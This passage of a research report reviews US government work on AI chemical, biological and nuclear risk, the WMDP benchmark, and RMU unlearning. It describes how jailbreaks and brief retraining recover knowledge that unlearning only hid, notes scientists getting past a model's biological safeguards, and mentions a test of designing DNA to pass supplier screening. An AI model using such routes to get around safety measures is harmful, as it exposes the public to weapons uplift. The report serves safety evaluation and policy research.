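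NIST therefore did what the clause literally required but did not keep its own promise. It had good reason to be slow, since a public test of weapons knowledge might be hazardous, and any private test would not have been posted online. In January 2025, a company that wanted to check its model for biological or cyber dangers could get only draft advice from NIST on how to choose or design a test, and had to find the test questions elsewhere.

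## What did other agencies conclude about biological, chemical and nuclear risk?

The order led to three public reports on these dangers and a series of secret tests. In June 2024 the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could make chemical and biological attacks easier. In July the Commerce Department wrote that no existing model helped people make such weapons more than the internet did. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that AI tools could help design toxins but could not design a new virus. The Energy Department tested models for nuclear dangers and released almost nothing about the results. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because each body answered a different question.

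### Homeland Security's warning

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report that clause 4.4(a)(i) required. It finished the 24-page document in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The office prepared the report through consultation, as the order had directed.

The order asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop in an interview (*DHS official*) that chemical formulas and biological recipes are widely available online, where AI models can learn from them, whereas nuclear research is often on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats.

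The office worried about two groups of models. Chatbots could give attackers information about making and delivering chemical and biological weapons. Specialized models, such as biological design tools and chemical retrosynthesis tools (which work backward from a molecule to the steps for making it), could help with design. An attacker would still need a laboratory, but the office warned that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might provide one, possibly without learning who the customer was (Nextgov, *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024).

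Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the office found high failure rates, invented results and doubtful data in some of the specialized models, but expected accuracy to improve. Callahan compared using a chatbot to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and said that later models might be more like a graduate student. She thought the danger of a design moving from the screen into the real world was perhaps three to five years away, and hoped that step would still be difficult then.

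The office's recommendations covered data, tools and models:

- criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases on which AI could train
- stricter customer checks for high-risk design tools, and more oversight of remote laboratories
- protection of model weights against theft and leaks
- a standard framework for outside red-teaming before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards
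- weapons training for evaluators who pass background checks
- test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses"

The last proposal could have supplied the pass mark that the order lacked, but FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations* pointed out that the office did not explain how it would work. To write such a test, officials would have had to agree on which answers were dangerous, and Callahan said that even the companies were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

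The order had also asked for advice on whether safety evaluations should be compulsory. The office noted that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research and development, but its recommendations were not binding and were mostly for guidance and the use of existing laws, such as export controls. Callahan said that AI regulation was reactive and would probably answer "yesterday's problem".

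### Commerce's marginal risk standard

Clause 4.6 gave the Commerce Department the narrower question of what to do about powerful models that anyone can download. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and held two public events. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) assessed marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to existing dangers.

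A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that can explain how a certain toxin damages cells:

1. **Open models must be more dangerous than closed ones.** If a closed chatbot gives everyone the same explanation, publishing the weights adds nothing.
2. **The model must be more dangerous than other technology.** If a search engine or a much smaller model gives the same explanation, the danger does not come from this kind of model.
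3. **The new model must be more dangerous than those already published.** If people can already download a model that gives the explanation, stopping the new one achieves little.

This standard guards against banning a model for repeating information already available in a library. However, the third condition has a weakness when companies release many models. Each might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so none would add much marginal risk even as the total danger grew considerably. NTIA recognized part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

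On weapons, NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" compared with information on the internet. But a few paragraphs earlier, it had said it was unclear how models compared with search engines. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because earlier evaluations had not covered every model and OpenAI's testers had finished their research faster with GPT-4 than with search engines alone.

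NTIA was more confident that any future danger from an open model would be hard to contain, because the developer can't recall the model or monitor it for misuse. Like Sandbrink, NTIA treated biological design tools as a separate danger. It argued that officials should consider any sufficiently capable tool, even one too small to meet the order's definition.

Supporters of restrictions argued that limiting access to model weights, especially those of models trained on biological data, could keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and hostile states. Opponents replied that restrictions would slow safety research and drive talent abroad, and that other countries might publish similar models anyway. Some opponents also thought the First Amendment protected publishing weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

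NTIA decided that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but did not rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Closed models would serve as an early warning. For example, if open models usually catch up with closed ones after a year, finding a dangerous ability in a closed model gives officials about a year to prepare. NTIA therefore wanted the government to measure this lag and, where it had the authority, to require audits of some closed models.

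Waiting for evidence strong enough to justify a restriction works only if that evidence appears before a model's weights are public. NTIA acknowledged that it might appear only after release. It also wrote that the government did "not currently have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond" to many of the risks. Waiting was reasonable when the known danger was small, but it relied on a monitoring system that did not yet exist.

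### The Energy Department's nuclear tests

The Energy Department had some of the capacity that NTIA wanted. According to the White House, by October 2024 the department had used the evaluation tools that section 4.1(b) called for to test AI models for risks to nuclear security. The White House did not name the models or give any results.

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of linked computers. Many exist to try out new chips, so the number of testbeds is a poor measure of how much testing for dangerous capabilities takes place. But laboratory staff also use testbeds to red-team models for risks involving weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Some of the department's systems can hold classified data, so testers could compare a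 chatbot's answer with secret weapons information, which an AI company cannot do by itself.

The department did this work through its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program that was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company did not disclose the findings because the subject was sensitive.

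After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier looks for people who seem to be trying to get help building a bomb, but does not measure whether Claude could give them that help.

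The classifier was hard to build because NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the solution. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. The company then generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these prompts, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

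The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless, too few to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 9 percent chance of flagging none out of 80. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful, that classifier would raise about 30 false alarms for each harmful conversation.

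The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic used it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considered the effort "security theater". In comments summarized in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong objection to the idea that Claude might reveal a secret bomb design, but a weaker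 one if the danger is that a model could piece together useful knowledge from many public sources, which was one of Callahan's concerns about chemistry and biology. NNSA's red-teaming results might help settle the question, but outsiders cannot see them.

An attacker with help from a knowledgeable AI model would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers and well-established security systems greatly reduce the risk that AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities. It considered biology and cybersecurity less well protected by such measures.

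NNSA's partnership with Anthropic also depended on politics. In March 2026, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology immediately.

### Who was to test for what

On 24 October 2024, before the NNSA pilot became public, Biden assigned each hazard to particular agencies in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table shows the main testing duties, with day counts converted to dates.

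| Agency | Hazard | Type of test | Duty and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyber, biological, chemical, and harmful autonomous behavior | Unclassified | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release, by 22 April 2025 |
| National Security Agency | Cyber | Classified | Develop the ability to test models rapidly, by 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Nuclear and radiological | Classified and unclassified | Seek to develop the ability to test models rapidly, by 21 February 2025, and complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, by 22 April 2025 |
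| Energy Department, Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute | Chemical and biological | Classified | Write a roadmap for future evaluations, by 22 May 2025 |
| Energy Department | Chemical and biological | Classified | Set up a pilot project with facilities for testing, by 21 July 2025 |

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA had to finish its initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make it more dangerous. Testing the fine-tuned version would help show what a thief or a user of an open model could achieve by altering the weights.

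The memorandum called for classified tests of AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks and gave agencies seven months to plan them. The plan had to ensure that nobody would misconstrue the evaluations as "offensive capability development". A foreign government might think that researchers who check whether a model can make a pathogen more dangerous are running a weapons program. The Energy and Commerce Departments had already agreed to work on classified chemical and biological evaluations, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

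Testing remained voluntary for companies, but agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the president at least once a year on their findings and whether their methods were adequate.

Every deadline in the table fell after 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order. Some of the work continued. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses the department's new term for AI, still lists adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The institute had done unclassified work while other agencies ran classified tests. In May 2026, however, Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the institute's successor, CAISI, would oversee tests of those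 companies' models in classified environments.

### What biological tools could and could not do in 2025

The National Academies announced its study on 14 March 2025, nearly eight weeks after Trump revoked the order that had requested it. The Defense Department paid for the work, according to Fuller's news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (2025). The expert committee's subject was narrower than Homeland Security's. It examined AI tools made for biology and was asked to focus on transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic.

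In the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the committee asked how much AI added to what biologists could do without it, and reached a different answer for each of three tasks:

- **Designing toxins.** Existing tools could design and redesign them. The committee expected any resulting harm to be local, since a toxin does not spread from person to person as a virus does.
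- **Making existing viruses or bacteria more harmful.** Tools might be able to predict a few specific features linked to severe disease. Scarce data and the complexity of living things limited how well they worked.
- **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The difference is largely due to data. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public database of about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Many toxins are proteins, so tools for designing useful proteins can help design toxins too. Researchers had no comparable collection linking the genes of viruses to how easily they spread or how sick they make people.

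Laboratory work was the other limit. Biological engineers design something, build it, test it and learn from the result, usually many times. The committee found that AI helped most with ideas and design, and could also help analyze results, but did not necessarily make building or testing easier. An AI-designed virus is harmless until someone makes it, and the design may not work. The committee warned that automated laboratories might make building and testing easier.

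It recommended an "if-then" strategy to the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. If researchers assemble a dataset that could teach models a dangerous skill, officials should start testing new models for that skill. If a model acquires it, officials should look for attempts at misuse and assess the risk of weapons development. This strategy would warn officials before anyone trained a dangerous model, and they would not have to guess how much training compute makes a biological model dangerous.

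The committee also wanted the government to build large, high-quality biological datasets, because scientists need them to develop medicines and detect outbreaks. But it had found that a lack of data was one of the main obstacles to misuse, so these datasets could also make misuse easier. Homeland Security had proposed keeping some sensitive data out of public databases. The two proposals are compatible if officials can separate dangerous data from the rest, but studies of how a virus causes disease can help people design both vaccines and weapons. The committee suggested weighing the risks and benefits.

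### Where the agencies disagreed

Homeland Security wanted stricter limits on access to biological design tools, while the National Academies found that the tools could not yet create a new pandemic virus. These positions seem to differ because of scope and timing. Homeland Security was concerned with chemical and biological attacks of any size, including the use of a toxin against a single building, and the Academies' finding on toxins supports that concern. Homeland Security also tried to anticipate the near future, whereas the Academies' three findings described tools that existed in early 2025.

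NTIA's statement that no model gave more help than the internet is harder to reconcile with Homeland Security's warning. The two differ partly because NTIA wanted evidence strong enough to justify restricting a technology with many benefits, while Homeland Security only had to identify what might go wrong. Most of Homeland Security's warnings used words such as "could" and "may". NTIA's comparison with the internet also suits chatbots better than design tools, because a search engine can find a published recipe but cannot design a new protein.

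All three agreed that making a weapon would be harder than getting information about it. This was still the position in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (November 2026), which explained that someone must physically make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works. Many such designs might fail and pose no danger.

The barrier may be getting lower, however. The Congressional Research Service also described laboratories in which AI can run experiments with little or no human involvement, the development the Academies had warned about. It did not estimate how much these laboratories would help an attacker or reassess the Academies' findings on toxins, altered viruses and new viruses one by one. It cited NIST's warning that AI might design dangerous DNA sequences that existing screening tools cannot detect. The Academies had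 raised the same concern about toxins.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its models' biological safeguards. The company did not claim that they intended harm. The case shows that determined users could obtain restricted help, but not that this help would have been enough to make a weapon.

Federal biosecurity policy in 2026 focused more on physical work than on AI models. A policy on high-risk research, issued in July, covers plans to create or modify certain dangerous agents, including plans based on computer designs. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, is involved. In November the White House issued new rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. These apply to suppliers and their customers, but generally not to the developers of the AI models that design the sequences.

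## How did the order shape the WMDP benchmark?

From March 2024, companies could download the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It gave them ready-made questions about dangerous biology and hacking, which they could not get from NIST. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI brought together more than twenty universities, consultants and industry partners to write it, according to the center's *The WMDP Benchmark*.

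*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) begins with the order, which it says highlighted the risk of language models helping malicious people develop biological, cyber and chemical weapons. Governments and AI companies were building tests for such dangers, but the tests were private and covered only a few scenarios. Outside researchers therefore had no common way to measure the danger or to check whether a safeguard reduced it.

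The order did not ask for the WMDP benchmark, and its influence on the benchmark is hard to separate from other influences. Li and colleagues also cited an international declaration from November 2023 and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. They released thousands of expert-written questions within about five months of the order, so the project may well have begun before the order. WMDP also has no sections on nuclear or radiological weapons, or on models that deceive their overseers, all of which the order lists as dangers.

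### What the questions cover

The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 each. For each field, specialists first wrote a threat model, an account of how an attacker would proceed and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions that the attacker might need to answer.

| Field | Questions | Stages in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Planning an attack; designing, making and testing an agent; releasing it |
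| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Studying a target, finding flaws and building tools to exploit them, breaking in, keeping control |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining materials, making and purifying a compound, moving it undetected, using it |

The questions are spread unevenly over these stages. In biology, Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that spread from person to person, and deliberately included little about how to release them. In cybersecurity, they concentrated on finding flaws and building exploits, the subject of about two-thirds of the cyber questions in the first release. That work is often the hardest part of an attack, and once someone has packaged an exploit into a tool, much less skilled people can use it.

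A common objection to testing knowledge is that attackers mostly lack materials and equipment, as OpenAI had concluded when it assessed GPT-4. Li and colleagues replied that automated laboratories and outsourcing may reduce this obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get around it, such as knowledge of weaknesses in DNA order screening. These are good reasons to include knowledge in a test, but they do not show how much of the danger comes from knowledge.

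### How a harmless question can stand in for a dangerous one

A public test of weapons knowledge could itself teach people about weapons, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. This could be a precursor that people learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge, a neighbor from a closely related topic, or a component of the dangerous knowledge.

Suppose a restaurant wants to know whether a chatbot could reproduce its secret salad dressing, but does not want to print the recipe in a test. It could ask this instead:

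*Which ingredient helps keep oil and vinegar from separating? A. Salt. B. Mustard. C. Sugar. D. Pepper.*

The answer is mustard, and the reason is in any cookbook. A chatbot that fails many such questions probably can't reproduce the dressing, but one that answers them all correctly may still not know this dressing, even though it knows a lot about dressings.

At least two experts from different organizations checked every WMDP question for quality. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists reviewed each question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against US export control rules, which restrict the spread of some technical information with military uses.

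The team had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and these could be used to check the public ones. If the public questions were a good proxy, a model should score about the same on both sets. Both models that Li and colleagues tested did, before and after they were altered to remove dangerous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge. But the private questions were also a written test, so the comparison doesn't show whether either set tracks the ability to make a weapon.

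### What a score means

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger closer examination, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. The US AI Safety Institute gave similar advice four months later.

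High scores also exaggerate what models know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent in biology. They also gave three language models only the four possible answers to each question, without the question itself. The models still chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each model had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

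A biology score of 50 percent might therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of viruses. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a stricter test. A model they had trained scored 73 percent on the dropped questions and 43 percent on the rest.

Li and colleagues had warned that many of the biology questions came from freely available papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could answer from memory without understanding the subject. They also warned that the benchmark would not keep up with new threats, and that a good result on it alone could give a false sense of safety.

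Developers still use WMDP. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open-weight models scored 78 to 86 percent in biology and 65 to 77 percent in chemistry, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart. The models almost never refused to answer, which matters because a refusal can look like ignorance.

### Removing knowledge with RMU

Li and colleagues wanted WMDP to help researchers reduce the danger as well as measure it. Most companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak can get around the refusal because the knowledge is still in the model. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. If it worked perfectly, a successful jailbreak would give an attacker nothing useful.

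Their method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms these lists in one layer after another. RMU starts with two copies of a model, keeps one frozen, and trains the other to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many passages:

‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

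Here, f is a passage of hazardous text and r is a passage of ordinary text. The activations at one chosen layer are h in the changing copy and h₀ in the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance.

- The forget term, on the left, pushes the activations for hazardous text toward c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets how far to go.
- The retain term, on the right, keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The weight α sets how much this matters.

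As a toy example, suppose that each passage has only two activations, that the random target c·u is (6, 8), and that α is 100. Partway through training, a hazardous passage is at (1, 2), so its squared distance from the target is 25 + 36 = 61. An ordinary passage has drifted from (3, 1) to (3, 2), a squared distance of 1, which is multiplied by α to give 100. The total is 161. The ordinary passage's small drift adds more to this total than the hazardous passage's large distance from the target, so training will correct the drift while it continues to scramble the hazardous passage.

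Li and colleagues took the hazardous text from the biology papers they had used to write questions, and from passages about offensive hacking on the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They did not train on the WMDP questions, so a lower score could not come from training the model to get those particular questions wrong. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's other abilities.

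### How well it worked

The March 2024 release used an earlier form of the method, called CUT. It used a direction meant to push the model toward a novice's level of knowledge, rather than the random one. Li and colleagues found this direction by giving the model one prompt that called it a novice in some field and another that called it an expert, then subtracting one set of activations from the other.

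CUT brought scores close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by only 1.5 points.

RMU did about as well when other researchers repeated the experiment on the same model. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), Zephyr-7B scored 28.4 percent on WMDP and 56.9 percent on MMLU after RMU. But Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found much more damage when they used RMU on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They removed biology and cyber knowledge in separate experiments and tested the model on a reduced set of WMDP questions. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning.

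| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU for biology | 64.0 → 26.7 | not given | 65.1 → 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU for cybersecurity | not given | 57.6 → 28.7 | 65.1 → 52.8 |

The choice of ordinary text may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used general articles, whereas Xiao and colleagues used text from fields close to the hazardous material. It is hard to scramble one passage about viruses while preserving another. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection* reports that RMU reduced Zephyr's average WMDP score only from 54.7 to 44.8 percent when the ordinary and hazardous text came from the same field.

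General articles have a drawback too, because they do little to protect harmless knowledge in nearby subjects. After CUT, Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, while its college biology score hardly changed. The larger Yi-34B's score on computer security fell from 84 to 46 percent. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with RMU. When they removed knowledge of international and professional law, the score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 37.0 percent.

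Removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to doctors, and removing its knowledge of computer security makes it less useful to the people who defend networks. Li and colleagues therefore suggested that companies give the public an unlearned model and let approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, have the original. The company would need to verify the identities and intentions of those users.

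The unlearned models' scores are also a little suspicious, because they are well below the 46 percent that a person who knew no biology would get by always choosing the longest answer. This suggests that the method removes facts and also disrupts how the model handles any text that resembles the hazardous material. When Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned Yi-34B with automatically generated prompts, it replied with gibberish.

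### Can people recover the knowledge?

Li and colleagues treated the gibberish as a good sign. The same attack had made the original Yi-34B answer in fewer than 50 steps, but it failed on the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The experiment used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, which did only slightly better than chance. When the benchmark came out, the Center for AI Safety said that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

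That claim was too strong, and the paper contained evidence against it. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered. They said their method was meant for closed models, whose weights stay with the company, and would not stop someone who could download a model and retrain it.

This experiment left open whether the model still held the knowledge after unlearning or had learned it again from the new text. Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to tell the difference in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, which also cites the order. They made a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining contained nothing about that fifth, so any of those facts that came back must have been in the model all along.

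For RMU and the other methods, the retrained model regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had under the same treatment, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing gives 25 percent. If the original scored 60 percent, for example, a retrained model with 88 percent of that accuracy would score about 53, recovering 28 of the 35 points above chance. Shortcuts in WMDP, such as choosing the longest answer, might also have helped the retrained model, but Deeb and Roger got a similar result with the dates of twentieth-century events, where that shortcut doesn't help. They concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

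Xiao and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026. Retraining raised the RMU model's cyber score from 28.7 to 54.6 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the points it had lost. The biology score rose from 26.7 to 49.8 percent, recovering about 62 percent of the lost points.

Xiao and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why retraining on a sample of the facts quickly reverses the changes made by existing methods. A model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions, which many different passages share, and existing methods make most of their changes along those directions. When Xiao and colleagues forced the changes into the less important directions and combined this with two other techniques, retraining raised the cyber score only from 25.9 to 31.6 percent. The model's general knowledge hardly suffered. This is a large improvement, though on a small model and against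 one kind of attack.

RMU holds up better against an attacker who can only send prompts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measured how hard it was to get hazardous biology answers from Zephyr in free-form text by dividing the length of each answer by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. The median ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.25 after RMU, so an attacker needed a prompt about twice as long to get the same answer. Extraction was still possible, and Deeb and Roger noted that other researchers had already got past RMU with hand-written jailbreaks.

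These results weaken the conclusion that Li and colleagues drew from low scores. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks knowledge of a subject if nobody has altered the model to do badly on it, but in an unlearned model the knowledge may only be hidden. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, so an open-weight model whose cyber knowledge returns after brief retraining could still meet the definition, whatever its score on release.

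Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to work better than adding safeguards after training. O'Brien and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. They built the filter largely from papers the WMDP team had collected for unlearning. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing required. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defense in the study withstood retraining combined with such a prompt.

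### From the order to the AI Action Plan

The benchmark had 4,157 questions when it was first released in March 2024. Li and colleagues had cut it to 3,668 by May and replaced the unlearning method CUT with RMU. Researchers still use the smaller set. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, describes it as a standard test of unlearning, paired with MMLU to check what a model retains.

The abstract of the paper's seventh version, from May 2024, cited Biden's order. Li and colleagues later posted an eighth version, whose abstract begins instead with the White House AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy document of July 2025. The version that the International Conference on Machine Learning published in July 2024 still cites the order. The eighth version also returns to the earlier count of 4,157 questions and the earlier name CUT, so the seventh is the better guide to the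 benchmark that people now use.

The Action Plan can't have prompted the benchmark, which came out sixteen months earlier. Li and colleagues may have replaced the order with the plan because the order was no longer in force and the plan was current policy. The replacement was easy because both documents express concern about AI helping people make weapons or attack computer systems. The order had given them a timely public reason for the project, but the benchmark's questions came from the experts' threat models and needed no revision when the policy changed.

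## Do later tests measure danger better than quiz questions do?

Later tests come closer to what an attacker would have to do, but the most realistic ones are slow, expensive and hard to interpret. Since WMDP, researchers have written harder questions about laboratory problems, had models try to hack practice computers, and run trials in which some people get a chatbot and others don't. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners could use a model that had outscored most virologists on a written test, but they were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet.

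### Why WMDP no longer separates the best models

*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared current models on WMDP's chemistry questions. Scores ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The top three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were within 1.2 points of one another, a difference of about five of the 408 questions.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives biology scores of 86.4 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a difference of about one question. The margin of error on each score was nearly two points. On the smaller set of chemistry questions it was more than four points, so even the gap between 76.5 and 73.3 percent could be due to chance.

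Scores from these two reports are also hard to compare with each other. The Beam testers measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, so it could not refuse or reason first. The other testers recorded a few refusals, so their models must have written out replies. Some developers no longer use WMDP. Anthropic's 2026 chemical and biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, do not include it.

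A harder quiz would again leave some room for scores to rise, and fresh, secret questions would make it more difficult for models to answer from memory and for developers to tune a model to the test. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that written answers may not predict success in a laboratory, and neither change would solve that problem.

### Questions that most experts get wrong

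The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to test something closer to practical skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, which had also led the work on WMDP. The questions cover troubleshooting in virology and include images. A similar question for bakers might show a flat loaf and list six statements about the yeast, the flour and the oven. The baker would score only by choosing every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would do that about once in 64 tries, compared with once in four on WMDP.

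Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged about 22 percent, though the all-or-nothing scoring and the time limit probably explain part of that low figure. Models faced the same scoring. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models.

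| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Experts | 22.1% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% (59% on the older version) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% (56% on the older version) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |

Progress on the test has been slow since Mythos Preview. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 switched ranks when Anthropic updated the way it ran the test, and the company doesn't consider such differences in score meaningful. It treats a score at or above the experts' average as notable, but o3 had already scored nearly twice that average in 2025, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between leading models.

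LAB-Bench, the multiple-choice test of practical research that the US AI Safety Institute used in 2024, has aged similarly. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company still used LAB-Bench under its own safety policy in May 2025. LAB-Bench is not among the tests Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview about a year later, when the company dropped those that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Volunteers in one study also found some of the questions posted in full online while looking for answers.

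Longer tasks can look much more realistic than a quiz and still depend on a scoring rule that nobody has checked against laboratory results. Anthropic also asks models to design DNA fragments that would pass a supplier's screening and still assemble into a working whole. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten targets. But Anthropic now doubts the automatic grading, which may accept designs that would not work and reject some that would, and it plans to drop the test.

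### Hacking practice computers

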